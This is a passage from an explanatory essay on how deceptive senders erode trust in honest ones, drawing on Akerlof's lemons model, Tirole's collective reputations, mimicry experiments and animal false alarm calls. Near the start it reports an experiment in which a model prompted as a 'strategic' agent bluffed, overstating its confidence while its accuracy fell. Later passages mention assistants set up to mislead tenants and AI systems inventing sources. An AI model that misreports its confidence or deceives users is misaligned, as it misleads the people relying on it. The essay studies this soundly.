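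The worked example shows why scepticism recovers so little. When 10% of agents are honest, a user who believes every high report is 0.03 per task worse off than if she had worked alone. A sceptic who refuses all reports avoids that loss, but she still misses the 0.15 she would have gained from honest agents, because she can't tell which tasks are easy. In the paper's calculation, the unrecoverable share of the loss rises from 59% when 10% of agents are honest to 95% when 90% are. When most agents are honest, believing high reports is usually the right policy, and a better-informed user would do much the same.

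More capable agents reduce the trusting user's loss but don't eliminate it. If every agent were strategic and none were of the more capable type, she would lose more than five times the potential gain. If all were of the more capable type, she would still lose 36% of it.

The experiment also included real mathematics questions, for which the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its stated confidence averaged 82% and it got 73% of answers right. Inside the game, its confidence averaged 86% and it got 67% right. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell, so only part of the increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy is clearly due to a change in how the model reports confidence.

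These figures come from one model, which was told in its prompt that it was a "strategic" agent whose signal need not match the truth. They therefore show how well the model performs in a role that rewards bluffing, and are less informative about how often it would bluff unasked. The KnownLieBench study, which gave models a business objective and never mentioned lying, is better evidence on that. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt, and other versions produced bluffing rates of up to 86% and losses of up to 85%. The researchers simulated the users with a formula that updates beliefs perfectly, and for the second round they assumed that strategic agents always bluff instead of measuring how often they did.

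Two rounds may also be too few to show the effects of a reputation. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a patient player who meets a series of short-lived opponents and announces an intended action to each. Such an announcement is easier to check than a confidence report, since others can compare it with what the player then does. A single failure doesn't contradict a claim to be 90% sure, so to expose an agent that misreports its confidence, someone has to track how many of its reports turn out.

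### Honest sellers who leave the market

So far each agent has had its own reputation, even if users at first judge it by the average for all agents. If users always judge each agent by that average, an honest agent may have no reason to stay honest.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated this with used cars. Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so selling any car could benefit both sides. But buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, whose average quality is *p*/2. These cars are worth an average of 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no cars sell.

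The same can happen to answers. In the earlier example, a user with the tenant's stakes who could not tell the reliable system from the unreliable one gained about 0.02 per answer when the unreliable system supplied 27% of the answers. If the reliable system's answers cost 0.05 each to produce, its developer could not recover that cost from such users, even though each answer is worth 0.95 to someone who knows which system it came from. The developer would withdraw, leaving only the unreliable system's answers, 70% of which would be false.

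Akerlof counts the loss of honest trade among the costs of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose. The rate of falsehoods in AI testimony can likewise rise when the more truthful systems leave, even if no system becomes less truthful.

Most large AI developers sell under their own names to people who can try the product first, so bad products are unlikely to drive out good ones as bad used cars do in Akerlof's model. The model fits better where the source is hidden, as with an unlabelled help window or an AI-written report that arrives by email.

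### Who bears the lost trust

Akerlof argues that quality falls because the rewards of good quality go mainly to the whole group that buyers judge together, and only slightly to the seller who provides it. The harm from deception likewise falls mainly on the group and only slightly on the sender who deceives.

Suppose ten developers each supply a tenth of the answers people receive, and 2% of each developer's answers are false. One developer then starts to deceive, which raises its rate to 12%. Users who can't tell the developers apart now face an overall rate of 3%. At the tenant's stakes, every answer loses 0.05 of its value, including those from the nine developers that changed nothing. If developers' earnings follow the value of their answers to users, the deceiver bears a tenth of the loss and its competitors bear the rest. Deception is then profitable if it brings in more than 0.05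 per answer. If users could tell the developers apart, the deceiver's own answers would lose 0.5 each, and deception would have to bring in more than that to be profitable.

If half of users can tell the developers apart, the deceiver loses 0.275 per answer, or 55% of the total loss. The actual split depends on how much people judge AI systems as a group, which researchers have begun to test.

Larger developers also have more reason than small ones to protect the reputation of AI in general. A developer that supplied 60% of all answers would bear 60% of the loss even under complete pooling. A small company that expects to close within a year has hardly any reason to protect that reputation. Once the pooled falsehood rate has passed the stopping threshold, a deceiver loses no more trust by deceiving further.

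### Reputations that newcomers inherit

Damage to a group's reputation can also outlast the members who caused it. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, working paper 1993, journal article 1996) models groups whose members have individual records that outsiders see only imperfectly. If outsiders saw these records perfectly, the group's reputation would not matter, and if they could not see them at all, no member would have a reason to behave well.

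Tirole applies the model to corrupt officials and to firms that sell goods of uncertain quality. In a version with senders, suppose 30% never deceive, 10% always do, and 60% do when they gain by it. Receivers give important work to senders they trust and minor work to the others. Important work is worth 1 more per period to a sender than minor work, and deceiving adds 0.2 with either kind. If a sender has ever deceived anyone, a receiver has a 50% chance of finding out. Receivers trust a sender with a clean record only if at least 80% of such senders are currently honest. Each period, newcomers replace 10% of senders. Senders value each period at 80% of the one before.

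These numbers allow two stable outcomes, with the senders' characters the same in both. If the 60% behave honestly, about 94% of senders with clean records are honest, so receivers trust them and a clean record is valuable. A sender that starts deceiving gains 0.2 per period but loses about 0.4 in expected future work. If the 60% deceive, only about 44% of senders with clean records are honest, so receivers trust nobody. A clean record then earns nothing, and deceiving is the better choice.

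Suppose the group starts in the good outcome, but for one period the gain from deceiving is so large that all of the 60% deceive. In this version of the model, further deception does not raise their chance of exposure, so they keep deceiving. Even if every newcomer who had a choice were honest, a clean record would not reach the 80% mark needed for trust until the tenth period. A newcomer who faces nine periods without trust is better off deceiving from the start, and so is the next one. Trust therefore never recovers, even long after the offenders have left. Tirole also shows that a one-period crackdown may fail to restore trust, because suspicion takes longer than that to fade.

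AI developers can escape this trap more easily than Tirole's officials. They can retrain a system that deceived people. The trap also requires receivers who cannot tell newcomers from old offenders, and users can often see that a product is new. The danger is greater when people judge all AI systems together, because a new, honest system then inherits its predecessors' reputation.

### What brands and penalties change

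Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences among the institutions that counter uncertainty about quality. With a brand name, customers can retaliate by no longer buying from a company that let them down. For AI systems, a brand name also means that more of the loss of trust falls on the deceiver and less on honest systems, provided that users know whose system they are using and eventually find out that it misled them.

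Buyers still judge everything sold under a brand together. Tirole's analysis of firms suggests how a company can manage that. Buyers of a car do not know who assembled it, but the workers have a reason to take care because the manufacturer can dismiss them for poor work. The threat is stronger in a firm with a good reputation, where the job is worth more. A developer could similarly withdraw a deceptive model or cut off a business customer that uses its models to mislead people.

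Penalties work even when users cannot tell senders apart. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) extends Crawford and Sobel's approach to senders who lose something by lying. Eilat and Neeman (2023) point out that the effect of these losses on what people can communicate depends on where the losses come from and what form they take.

Deterring bluffs in the last round of the Confidence Game takes a penalty larger than a refund of the fee. With the success rates used above, a bluff on a hard task earns the agent a fee of 0.1 and fails 80% of the time, so any fine above 0.125 for each failure after a high report makes bluffing unprofitable. Users could then believe every high report, however few agents are honest by nature. Honest agents would also pay the fine on the one easy task in ten that they fail, but a fine of about 0.125 would take only an eighth of their fees. With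 a refund alone, a bluffing agent would still keep the fee from the one bluff in five that succeeds.

A fine for proven lies would spare honest agents, but a failure alone does not prove that an agent lied. If investigators could prove only one lie in fifty, the fine would have to exceed fifty times the fee to deter lying.

Brands and penalties don't help much if the wrong party bears the consequences. When a letting agency sets up an assistant to mislead tenants about their deposits, the agency keeps the money, but tenants lose some trust in the developer of the underlying model and in AI systems in general. A fine on the agency would reach the party that gains from the deception, and so would a label showing tenants who wrote the assistant's instructions.

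## Harmless snakes and butterflies that look dangerous

Wild predators have no labels, brands or fines to protect them against false warnings. Biologists have run many experiments on how predators respond to these warnings, mostly to learn how copying a warning helps the mimic. Fewer of these experiments show whether predators attack the defended species more often because a mimic copies it, which would be similar to the harm that deceptive AI statements might do to honest ones.

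### Bates's idea

In 1862 the British naturalist Henry Bates proposed that some harmless species look like harmful ones because predators avoid both. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, and it can evolve in small steps. If birds eat slightly fewer of the harmless butterflies that look a little like a toxic species, those butterflies leave more offspring, and the likeness improves over many generations.

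In *Mimics without models*, Pfennig and Mullen (2010) explain that the idea predicts a mimic's protection should weaken as the defended species becomes rarer and vanish where that species is absent, because predators there have never had a reason to avoid the warning. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, wrote in 1867 that in most cases species that resemble each other live "together on the very same spot".

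Mimics may also lead predators to attack the defended species more often. A predator that eats a harmless banded animal may be more willing to attack the next one, which may be dangerous. A predator that knew the share of mimics would change its behaviour only when that share passed its stopping threshold, but one that learns from its recent meals might change much sooner.

### Clay snakes in coral snake country

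Coral snakes are highly venomous and have rings of red, black and yellow or white. The scarlet kingsnake in the American southeast and the Sonoran mountain kingsnake in Arizona look similar but are harmless. Both also live in places without coral snakes, so researchers can test Bates's prediction.

David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig published such a test in 2001. They put out about 1,200 snakes made of plasticine, a soft clay that keeps tooth marks, at 40 sites, according to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001). Coral snakes lived at 14 of the 24 sites in Arizona and half of the 16 in the Carolinas. The team tied the replicas to nails in groups of three, according to the University of North Carolina's magazine Endeavors. In each group, one had a kingsnake's rings, one had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one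 was plain brown. The striped replica tested whether predators simply avoid bright colours. Karin Pfennig later identified the attacks from the marks, without knowing where each replica had been.

If predators had ignored the patterns, a third of their attacks would have fallen on the ringed replicas. In Arizona, the share was about 13% where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they did not. For the Carolina results, Wong, in *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, quotes David Pfennig's figures of about 6% inside the coral snake's range and 50% outside it, but Endeavors gives 65% for outside. Either way, the rings protected a snake only where coral snakes lived. Attacks on ringed replicas increased gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become rarer. In Arizona, predators behaved differently at sites no more than about three miles apart.

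These results concern only the mimic, since none of the three replicas represented a coral snake. The team compared places with and without coral snakes, but testing whether kingsnakes harm coral snakes would require comparing places with and without kingsnakes. The low attack rates inside the coral snakes' range show that the warning still worked there despite the mimics, though it might have worked even better without them.

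In a 2007 follow-up, researchers placed ringed replicas in three regions outside the coral snake's range. One region had kingsnakes that closely resembled coral snakes, another had poor mimics, and the third had no mimics. Across all three regions, predators did not favour the ringed replicas, and they attacked them more often than chance would predict only where good mimics lived. Predators there may have learned, or evolved, to treat rings as a sign of safe, easily spotted food. This did not harm coral snakes, since none lived there, but it suggests that a warning can attract predators once every animal that carries it is harmless.

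Also in 2007, Harper and Pfennig's *Mimicry on the edge* compared Florida, near the centre of the coral snake's range, with North Carolina, on its edge. Florida's counties averaged 2.6 coral snakes per kingsnake and North Carolina's averaged 0.4, based on museum collections and published records, which are a rough guide to numbers in the wild. In each state the researchers put out 100 replicas of a kingsnake with a coral snake's proportions of red and black, 100 of a poorer mimic with more red and less black, and 100 of a plain brown snake.

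Predators in North Carolina attacked 21 of the 300 replicas. At the sites with attacks, an average of 12.5% of the attacks were on good mimics, 41% on poor mimics and 47% on brown snakes. In Florida, predators attacked good and poor mimics equally often, but they attacked only nine replicas in all, too few to show that they don't distinguish between the two.

Harper and Pfennig did not measure attacks on the defended species, the coral snake, either. But predators in North Carolina avoided their good mimics, which had the coral snake's colours, even though kingsnakes seem to outnumber coral snakes there. A coral snake would therefore probably still have been safe. The threshold rule predicts this when ignoring a true warning can be fatal.

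The eastern coral snake's red rings touch yellow ones, while the harmless scarlet kingsnake's touch black ones. For *Predator Cognition Permits Imperfect Coral Snake Mimicry* (2010), Kikuchi and Pfennig placed three kinds of replicas in equal numbers on the edge of the coral snake's range. Some were coral snakes, some were good mimics that differed from them only in the order of the rings, and some were poor mimics that also had the wrong proportions of red and black. Predators attacked 66 of the 537 replicas in the analysis. They attacked poor mimics significantly more often than the other two kinds, but attack rates on good mimics and coral snakes did not differ significantly.

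So the predators seem to have treated coral snakes and good mimics alike, even though the order of their rings differs. They may be unable to see the difference, or may not have time to look for it. A label that names the developer of an AI system could fail to help honest developers for the same reasons. The experiment can't show whether mimics raised the number of attacks on coral snakes, because mimics were abundant at all of its sites.

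Wallace's rule has many exceptions. In an informal survey of 12 pairs of mimics and the species they resemble, all North American butterflies or snakes, Pfennig and Mullen found that 10 of the mimics also lived outside the other species' range. The scarlet kingsnake lives up to 650 km beyond the coral snake's range, and about 60% of its own range has no coral snakes. One likely reason is that kingsnakes spread northwards within the past 10,000 years and coral snakes did not. Some birds also avoid the coral snake's pattern without having to learn it. In experiments, turquoise-browed motmots and great kiskadees avoided wooden rods painted with red, yellow and black rings.

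This inborn avoidance is only partly comparable to people's trust in AI. A predator that attacks a coral snake may not survive to learn from it, so avoidance probably changes mainly through natural selection over generations, while a person can lose trust in AI within hours. Predators that survive their mistakes and learn from them are a better comparison.

### Paper butterflies in two forests

Birds can learn from eating a bad-tasting butterfly. In *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018) studied two tropical butterflies that look nearly identical, though the white bands on their wings reflect light slightly differently. *Adelpha iphiclus* is probably toxic, because its caterpillars feed on plants that contain alkaloids, while *Adelpha serpa* is probably edible.

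At a reserve in Costa Rica, the researchers recorded 36 butterflies of the defended species and 22 of the mimic, so about 38% were mimics. In Ecuador they recorded 84 of the defended species and 1 mimic. In each country they put out 500 paper copies of each species, with plasticine bodies that would show beak marks. They also put out 500 copies each of an edible butterfly that looks different and of an *Adelpha* species that does not live in either place. They checked the copies daily for four days.

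| Paper butterfly | Attacked in Costa Rica | Attacked in Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Defended species | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Mimic | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Edible butterfly | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| Unfamiliar *Adelpha* | 10.2% | 4.0% |

Mimicry failed in Costa Rica, where birds attacked the mimic about as often as they attacked the edible butterfly. In Ecuador, birds attacked the mimic no more often than they attacked the defended species.

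Birds attacked both the defended species and the edible butterfly about three times as often in Costa Rica as in Ecuador. In both countries, the defended species received a little under 60% as many attacks as the edible one. The experiment therefore gives no sign that a greater share of mimics harmed the defended species. But birds attacked its copies only ten times in Ecuador, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

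Mimicry can fail in two ways. Predators may start ignoring the warning and attack every species that carries it, including the defended one, or they may learn to tell the mimic from the defended species, which harms only the mimic. The second seems to have happened in Costa Rica, where birds told the two apart even though their white bands differed less than in Ecuador. Perhaps birds in Ecuador could also see the difference but had little reason to act on it, because edible butterflies with this pattern were so rare there.

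Finkbeiner and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the sites could matter, including the local birds and the season. No one had tested whether the adult butterflies are toxic. Butterfly numbers also changed over the year, and in the three months before the Costa Rican experiment began, the researchers recorded twelve mimics and only one member of the defended species. Birds avoided the defended species anyway, perhaps because they remembered it from earlier. Observations suggest that vertebrate predators may remember distasteful prey for more than a year.

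### Feeding experiments

Experimenters can control the share of mimics by making the prey themselves. In 1960 the biologist Jane Brower gave caged starlings edible and distasteful mealworms that looked alike. According to Finkbeiner and colleagues' summary, the birds ate more of the edible mimics as the share of distasteful prey fell, but the mimics still had some protection when they made up 60% of the prey. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* cites this experiment and six other studies as evidence that defended prey also suffer more attacks as mimics become more common.

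The most direct recent evidence comes from *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* (Wagner, Kraker and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 Italian wall lizards chose among ants in eight bowls. Four bowls held *Crematogaster* ants, which defend themselves with a contact poison, and the other four held mostly edible ants that resembled them to varying degrees. The lizards ate 1.8 times as many edible ants as defended ones. But they ate fewer edible ants after encountering the defended ones, so the mimics benefited.

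Lizards ate 1.4 times as many defended ants from a bowl next to the mimics as from one farther away. Even lizards that had already learned to avoid defended ants became less careful after a few good experiences with mimics. The researchers repeatedly saw them eat a few mimics and then hastily snap up one or two defended ants without examining them.

Some of that difference may be due to the position of the bowls. When every bowl held mimics, lizards also ate somewhat more from the nearer bowl, though this could be chance. The comparison also left out lizards that ate nothing from the neighbouring mimic bowls, which may have been more cautious. The lizards had gone ten days without food, and there were as many mimics as defended ants. On the trails the two share in nature, there are only about 2.4 mimics for every 100 defended ants, so the harm there is probably much smaller.

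Experiments with birds have had mixed results. In *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, birds first learned that certain ants were unpalatable and then met edible spiders that mimic ants. Among birds trained on ants of uniform colour, a day with the mimics made them more likely to attack the ants. By contrast, *The Relationship between Sympatric Defended Species Depends upon Predators' Discriminatory Behaviour* describes an experiment with two kinds of defended prey, one milder than the other. Birds ate about as many of the better-defended prey when the two looked alike as when they looked different. The comparison involved only 20 birds, so it could have missed a modest effect. The lookalikes were also mildly defended, which made them a less rewarding meal than harmless ones.

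Many such experiments also fail to separate the effect of adding mimics from the effect of removing defended prey. If the total number of prey stays at 100, raising the number of mimics from 20 to 80 cuts the number of defended prey from 80 to 20. Predators then have more good experiences and fewer bad ones, and either change could make them bolder.

*Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida, 2008) separated the two effects in a computer simulation. The predators update their estimate of a marked animal's value as food each time they eat one, and gradually forget what they have learned. They attack marked prey only if they expect it to be at least as good as their other food. When the researchers held the number of defended prey constant and other food was plentiful, adding mimics did not increase the risk to the defended species. When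 other food was scarce, even a mildly distasteful lookalike increased that risk.

The risk also depended on the number of defended prey rather than their share of the total. A forgetful predator needs reminders, and it gets as many from 20 defended animals whether there are 10 mimics or 80. If people learn about AI in a similar way, extra deceptive statements would do less harm when they are added to honest ones than when they replace them. But a crucial difference is that painful mistakes remind the predator to heed a warning, while people's trust in AI answers usually depends on finding that they were right, which people may hardly notice.

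### How widely predators generalise

Dilution depends on which animals a predator treats as the same. A 2006 study of poison frogs in Ecuador suggests that this depends partly on how bad the predator's experience was. Two toxic species there have similar red-spotted backs but differently coloured patches where their legs meet the body. A harmless third species matches whichever toxic species lives nearby. Where both are present, it copies the less toxic one, even though the more toxic one is more common. Along the same trail, the researchers found 43 of the more toxic frogs and only 10 of the less toxic ones.

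To find out why, the researchers trained young chickens with one toxic species or the other, using six birds for each, and measured how long each chicken spent near a harmless mimic. Chickens that had learned from the less toxic frog avoided only its exact mimic, and spent about 27 seconds near the mimic of the other species, much the same as before training. Chickens that had learned from the more toxic frog avoided both mimics, and their time near the mimic of the less toxic species fell from about 49 seconds to 7. A harmless frog is therefore better protected if it resembles the less toxic species, because chickens that have learned from either species avoid it.

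The researchers did not measure whether mimics led to more attacks on either toxic species. They suggest that the mimic's choice spreads the harm across both species, which would let the mimic become more common before the warning stops working. In the overlap zone, the mimic already outnumbers the species it copies by 2.6 to 1.

With six chickens per group, the result is suggestive at best. If people generalise in the same way, a false answer that causes serious harm would make them wary of a wider range of AI systems than a trivial mistake would. The calculation for assistants A and B did not include this effect of severity.

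### Harmless members of a harmful species

In Batesian mimicry, the honest and false warnings come from different species, so a predator that can tell the species apart knows which warnings are honest. Telling species apart doesn't help with automimicry, in which some members of a defended species carry its warning but have little or no defence. According to *Diversity in warning coloration*, automimicry occurs mainly in species that get their toxins from food. *Condition dependence in biosynthesized chemical defenses* notes that biologists have found these poorly defended individuals in many groups, including *Heliconius* butterflies.

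An AI system that usually tells the truth but sometimes deceives is similar. A user who knows which system is speaking still can't tell which of its statements are false. Brands and labels that identify the system let the user learn its overall record, but they don't solve this problem.

Both works predict that automimics weaken the warning, and *Diversity in warning coloration* adds that predators then become more likely to attack any individual in the population. Predators can limit the damage by tasting prey first, which biologists call "go-slow" behaviour. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* tested when birds do this in twelve parks in Nanning, China, and Kyoto, Japan.

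For four days, the researchers put out 100 mealworms a day in each park on squares of a single colour. They had injected some with bitter quinine and the rest with water. Each city had one park for each share of harmless mealworms, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. In both cities, birds most often tasted and left mealworms when 40% or 60% were harmless. This fits the idea that birds sample most when the colour is least informative. It also resembles the earlier tenant calculation, in which checking was the best policy at intermediate falsehood rates. However, with only one park per share in each city, differences between parks could have affected the pattern.

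The researchers did not record the fates of bitter and harmless mealworms separately, so their results can't show whether the bitter ones were attacked more often when more of their neighbours were harmless. In Kyoto, attacks could hardly have increased, because birds attacked almost all the mealworms even when most were bitter. The researchers think this was because the winter there was colder and the birds hungrier.

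In earlier experiments, birds rejected a larger share of the prey they attacked when half were harmless than when a quarter were. They also ate more of the harmless prey they attacked than of the defended prey. Counts of attacks therefore overstate the harm to defended animals, many of which have tough, flexible bodies and survive being tasted, though they may still be injured.

Tasting an insect works well as a test for birds because a harmless insect cannot taste of a toxin it doesn't carry. An AI system that makes a false statement, however, can also invent a source or a test result to support it. A user who looks only at the evidence the system supplies may then accept the false statement, so the user needs an independent way to check it.

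## False alarm calls among birds and monkeys

A bird that eats a butterfly never meets it again, so it can learn only about the pattern on the wings. Animals that live near each other hear the same callers every day and could learn which of them raise false alarms. They are more like someone who uses the same AI assistant every week. Callers also have an incentive to deceive, because they can take the food a listener leaves behind when it runs for cover. As with AI systems, a false alarm counts as deceptive here if the caller gains from it, whatever the caller intends.

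### A lookout that steals

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, follows meerkats and pied babblers (another bird) while they look for food. When a drongo sees a predator approaching, it gives an alarm call and the other animals flee to cover. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give an alarm with no predator in sight and take the food that the fleeing animal leaves behind. Flower (2011) proposed in *Fork-tailed drongos use deceptive mimicked alarm calls to steal food* that drongos also copy other species' alarms for this purpose.

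Flower et al. (2014) watched 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert for 847.5 hours and recorded 688 attempts to steal food. They estimated that stolen food made up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight. That figure includes food stolen without deception, since about half of the thefts in Flower's earlier work on 50 drongos involved a false alarm, according to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*.

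The victims also gain from having drongos around, because with a drongo on lookout they spend less time watching for predators and find more food. Radford, Bell and colleagues, in *Singing for your supper*, suggest that such benefits may explain why many animals tolerate those that steal from them. A babbler that ignored every drongo would keep more of its food but lose its lookout. Recognising the caller doesn't solve this problem, since the same drongo gives both true and false alarms.

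### Changing the call

Researchers have heard drongos use 51 types of call in false alarms. Six are the drongo's own, and 45 are copies of other species' alarms. A single bird uses between 9 and 32 types.

Flower et al. tested what drongos gain by copying other species' alarm calls. They gave food to 20 babblers and played recorded drongo calls to them. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after a copied alarm than after one of the drongo's own. A copy of the babblers' alarm delayed feeding no longer than a copy of a starling's.

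In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard series of three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were the same, the babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third. They reacted as strongly as before if the third call switched from the drongo's own alarm to a copied starling alarm, or the reverse.

Wild drongos seem to take advantage of this. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their type of call about 74% of the time. They were more likely to change after a failed attempt, and those that changed after a failure were more likely to succeed. Both differences barely reached statistical significance, and the second is based on 60 attempts. Flower et al. think listeners may eventually get used to a drongo's whole repertoire, so the advantage may be temporary.

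A babbler that has heard three false starling alarms might also react less to a real starling's alarm, even though the starling has deceived nobody. The researchers did not test this. Such an effect would closely resemble one AI system's deception making people doubt another system's honest statements. The deceiver can escape distrust by changing its call, much as a company could by relaunching a misleading chatbot under a new name.

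### Distrust of a caller

Flower et al. point out that animals able to recognise individuals could resist this tactic by judging a caller's reputation across all its calls. Siberian jays do judge warnings by who gives them. They live in territorial groups and call to warn of perched predators. Neighbours that intrude on a territory sometimes give the same warning when there is no predator, to get at food.

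In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or an unknown bird. They responded less to unknown birds even though those birds had no record of deceiving them. This protects the breeders from deceivers they have not yet met, but it also weakens their response to honest strangers. Newcomers in Tirole's model of collective reputation have a similar problem.

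Receivers may also judge callers by rank. Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, cites research in which captive rhesus macaques were more sceptical of alarms from low-ranking animals than from high-ranking ones. This rule is reasonable if low-ranking animals raise more false alarms on average, but it pools all low-ranking callers together, so honest ones are doubted too.

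### Distrust of a topic

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm, and they look up or run into bushes when they hear the eagle alarm. Recordings alone produce these reactions. *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys* (Allen, 2013) describes experiments, published in 1980, in which Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney played calls to vervets in Kenya from loudspeakers hidden in bushes.

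Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, summarise two later tests, published in 1988. In one, they repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to another when no leopard was near. The listener soon stopped responding. They then played the same monkey's eagle alarm, and the listener responded as strongly as if a monkey had seen an eagle.

The other test used two calls that vervets give when they meet a neighbouring group. One is a long trill called a "wrr", and the other, the "chutter", is more common when the encounter turns aggressive. A listener that had learned to ignore one monkey's wrr also responded weakly to that monkey's chutter, even though the two calls sound different. Distrust therefore spread to another call about the same thing but not to a call about something else.

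In both tests the second call came from the same monkey as the first, so neither result shows whether the listener would also have doubted other monkeys. Wheeler cites the 1988 study as one of several in which animals more often ignored unreliable individuals or classes of individuals. These findings are consistent with animals distrusting the unreliable caller, but they don't settle how much, if at all, the animals also distrust others.

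The babblers' response recovered when the call changed from a drongo's alarm to a starling's, even though both warned of danger, while the vervets' weaker response carried over to a call that sounded different. This difference may arise because the babblers' switch also changed the apparent caller, whereas the vervets heard the same individual throughout. The carry-over also makes the vervet result harder to explain as listeners simply getting used to a repeated sound.

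Distrusting an assistant only on the topic it got wrong makes sense when the error was honest, since an assistant that is out of date on tenancy law may still be reliable about cooking. This works less well for deception, where the sender's interest matters more than the subject. If a letting agency's assistant misleads a tenant about a deposit, the tenant should also doubt what it says about repairs, which the agency would have to pay for, but has less reason to doubt its directions to the office.

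### Distrust of a situation

The tufted capuchins of Iguazú National Park in Argentina compete fiercely for good food, and high-ranking monkeys can keep the others away from it. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) put pieces of banana on wooden platforms hung from branches and watched one group. The monkeys give quick bursts of a call known as the "hiccup" when they meet cats or snakes. Wheeler counted a burst as a deceptive false alarm only if there was no sign of a predator, no other monkey had just called, and the caller was not under attack.

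Such alarms occurred in 25 of 499 observation periods. Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of the 25. In 20 cases the caller was within two metres of a platform with food, although callers spent only about 43% of their time that close. At least one neighbour fled after 10 of the alarms, and in seven of these cases the caller probably got more to eat as a result.

The callers may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Wheeler suggests that they might have learned that calling brings food, or that they might call because competition raises their stress.

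Wheeler's 2010 study compared how monkeys in this group reacted to hiccup alarms with no visible cause, at the platforms and in natural conditions without contested food.

| Listener's reaction | Away from contested food (44 alarms) | At the feeding platforms (105 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fled | 27% | 8% |
| Only looked around | 25% | 22% |
| Did not react | 48% | 70% |

The monkeys fled much less often at the platforms, but the share that only looked around hardly changed. A monkey that flees can lose its place at the food, while one that looks around gives up very little and can check for danger first, like the tenant who looks up the law before acting on an answer.

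Another possible explanation is that false alarms might sound slightly different from real ones, so that listeners could tell them apart. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt tested this in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (2013) by analysing 163 bouts of calling. Once they allowed for differences between individual monkeys, a statistical classifier could assign only 37% of calls to the correct one of three contexts, compared with 33% expected by chance.

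The researchers also played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food. These monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and to 10 of 12 alarms that callers had given in response to predators or lifelike imitations. Monkeys at the platforms had mostly ignored calls of this kind, which suggests that the monkeys' response depended on the setting.

It is still unclear why the setting matters. Capuchins may doubt alarms near contested food because many alarms there are false, or they may ignore all sounds while competing. Wheeler also predicted that monkeys more than two metres from a platform would flee more readily than those on it, since they had less to lose, but they fled after only 2 of 54 alarms. Wheeler suggests this was because they were farther from the caller, and so from any predator it might have seen.

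Vervets take the situation into account too. Males in one South African population bark at predators on the ground and during fights with neighbouring groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a male's bark to eight females, once during an encounter with a neighbouring group and once at a quiet time. During the encounters, the females looked towards the loudspeaker for less time and were less watchful. It made no detectable difference whether the male had originally barked at a predator or in a fight. The bark need not be deceptive here, since listeners can use the situation to work out what an ambiguous call means.

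Golden snub-nosed monkeys are a counterexample. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently deceptive alarms became more common when competition for food was high, but listeners were also most likely to respond then. The paper notes that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress, in which case responding to it would not be a mistake.

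If capuchins do discount alarms near contested food, honest alarms there also become less effective. When a monkey beside a platform spots a real ocelot, its call sounds like a false alarm, so its neighbours are probably less likely to flee. Wheeler could not measure this effect because the 2010 comparison left out alarms with a known cause.

### Why listeners still respond

According to Wheeler, earlier studies of birds found that listeners regularly fled to cover even when false alarms outnumbered true ones. A listener that flees from a false alarm loses a little food, while one that ignores a true alarm may die, so false alarms must be very common before listeners stop responding. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* similarly describes drongos' false alarms as something babblers must tolerate in return for better defence against predators.

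The same stakes determine how much a receiver gains by distrusting statements only in certain situations. Suppose 80 of every 100 statements come from settings where nobody gains by deceiving, and 5% of these are false. The other 20 come from settings where somebody does gain, and 95% of these are false. Overall, 23% of the statements are false.

An animal that saves 9 by heeding a true alarm and loses 1 by heeding a false one gains an average of 6.70 per alarm if it responds to all of them. It gains 6.80 if it ignores only the alarms from the suspect settings. An animal that can't tell the settings apart therefore gains only 0.10 less per alarm.

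Sorting matters far more at the tenant's stakes, as it did with the two pooled AI systems. A tenant who can't tell the settings apart gets nothing, because 23% is above the 20% threshold, while one who follows only the answers from settings where nobody gains by deceiving gets an average of 0.60 per answer. In both examples, a receiver who sorts this way also discards the 1 in 20 statements from the suspect settings that are true.

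## False alarms from machines and weather services

Automated alarms are often wrong but almost never deceptive. A drongo may get a meal by raising a false alarm, but nobody gains when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. Research on automated alarms therefore shows how unreliability alone affects a warning.

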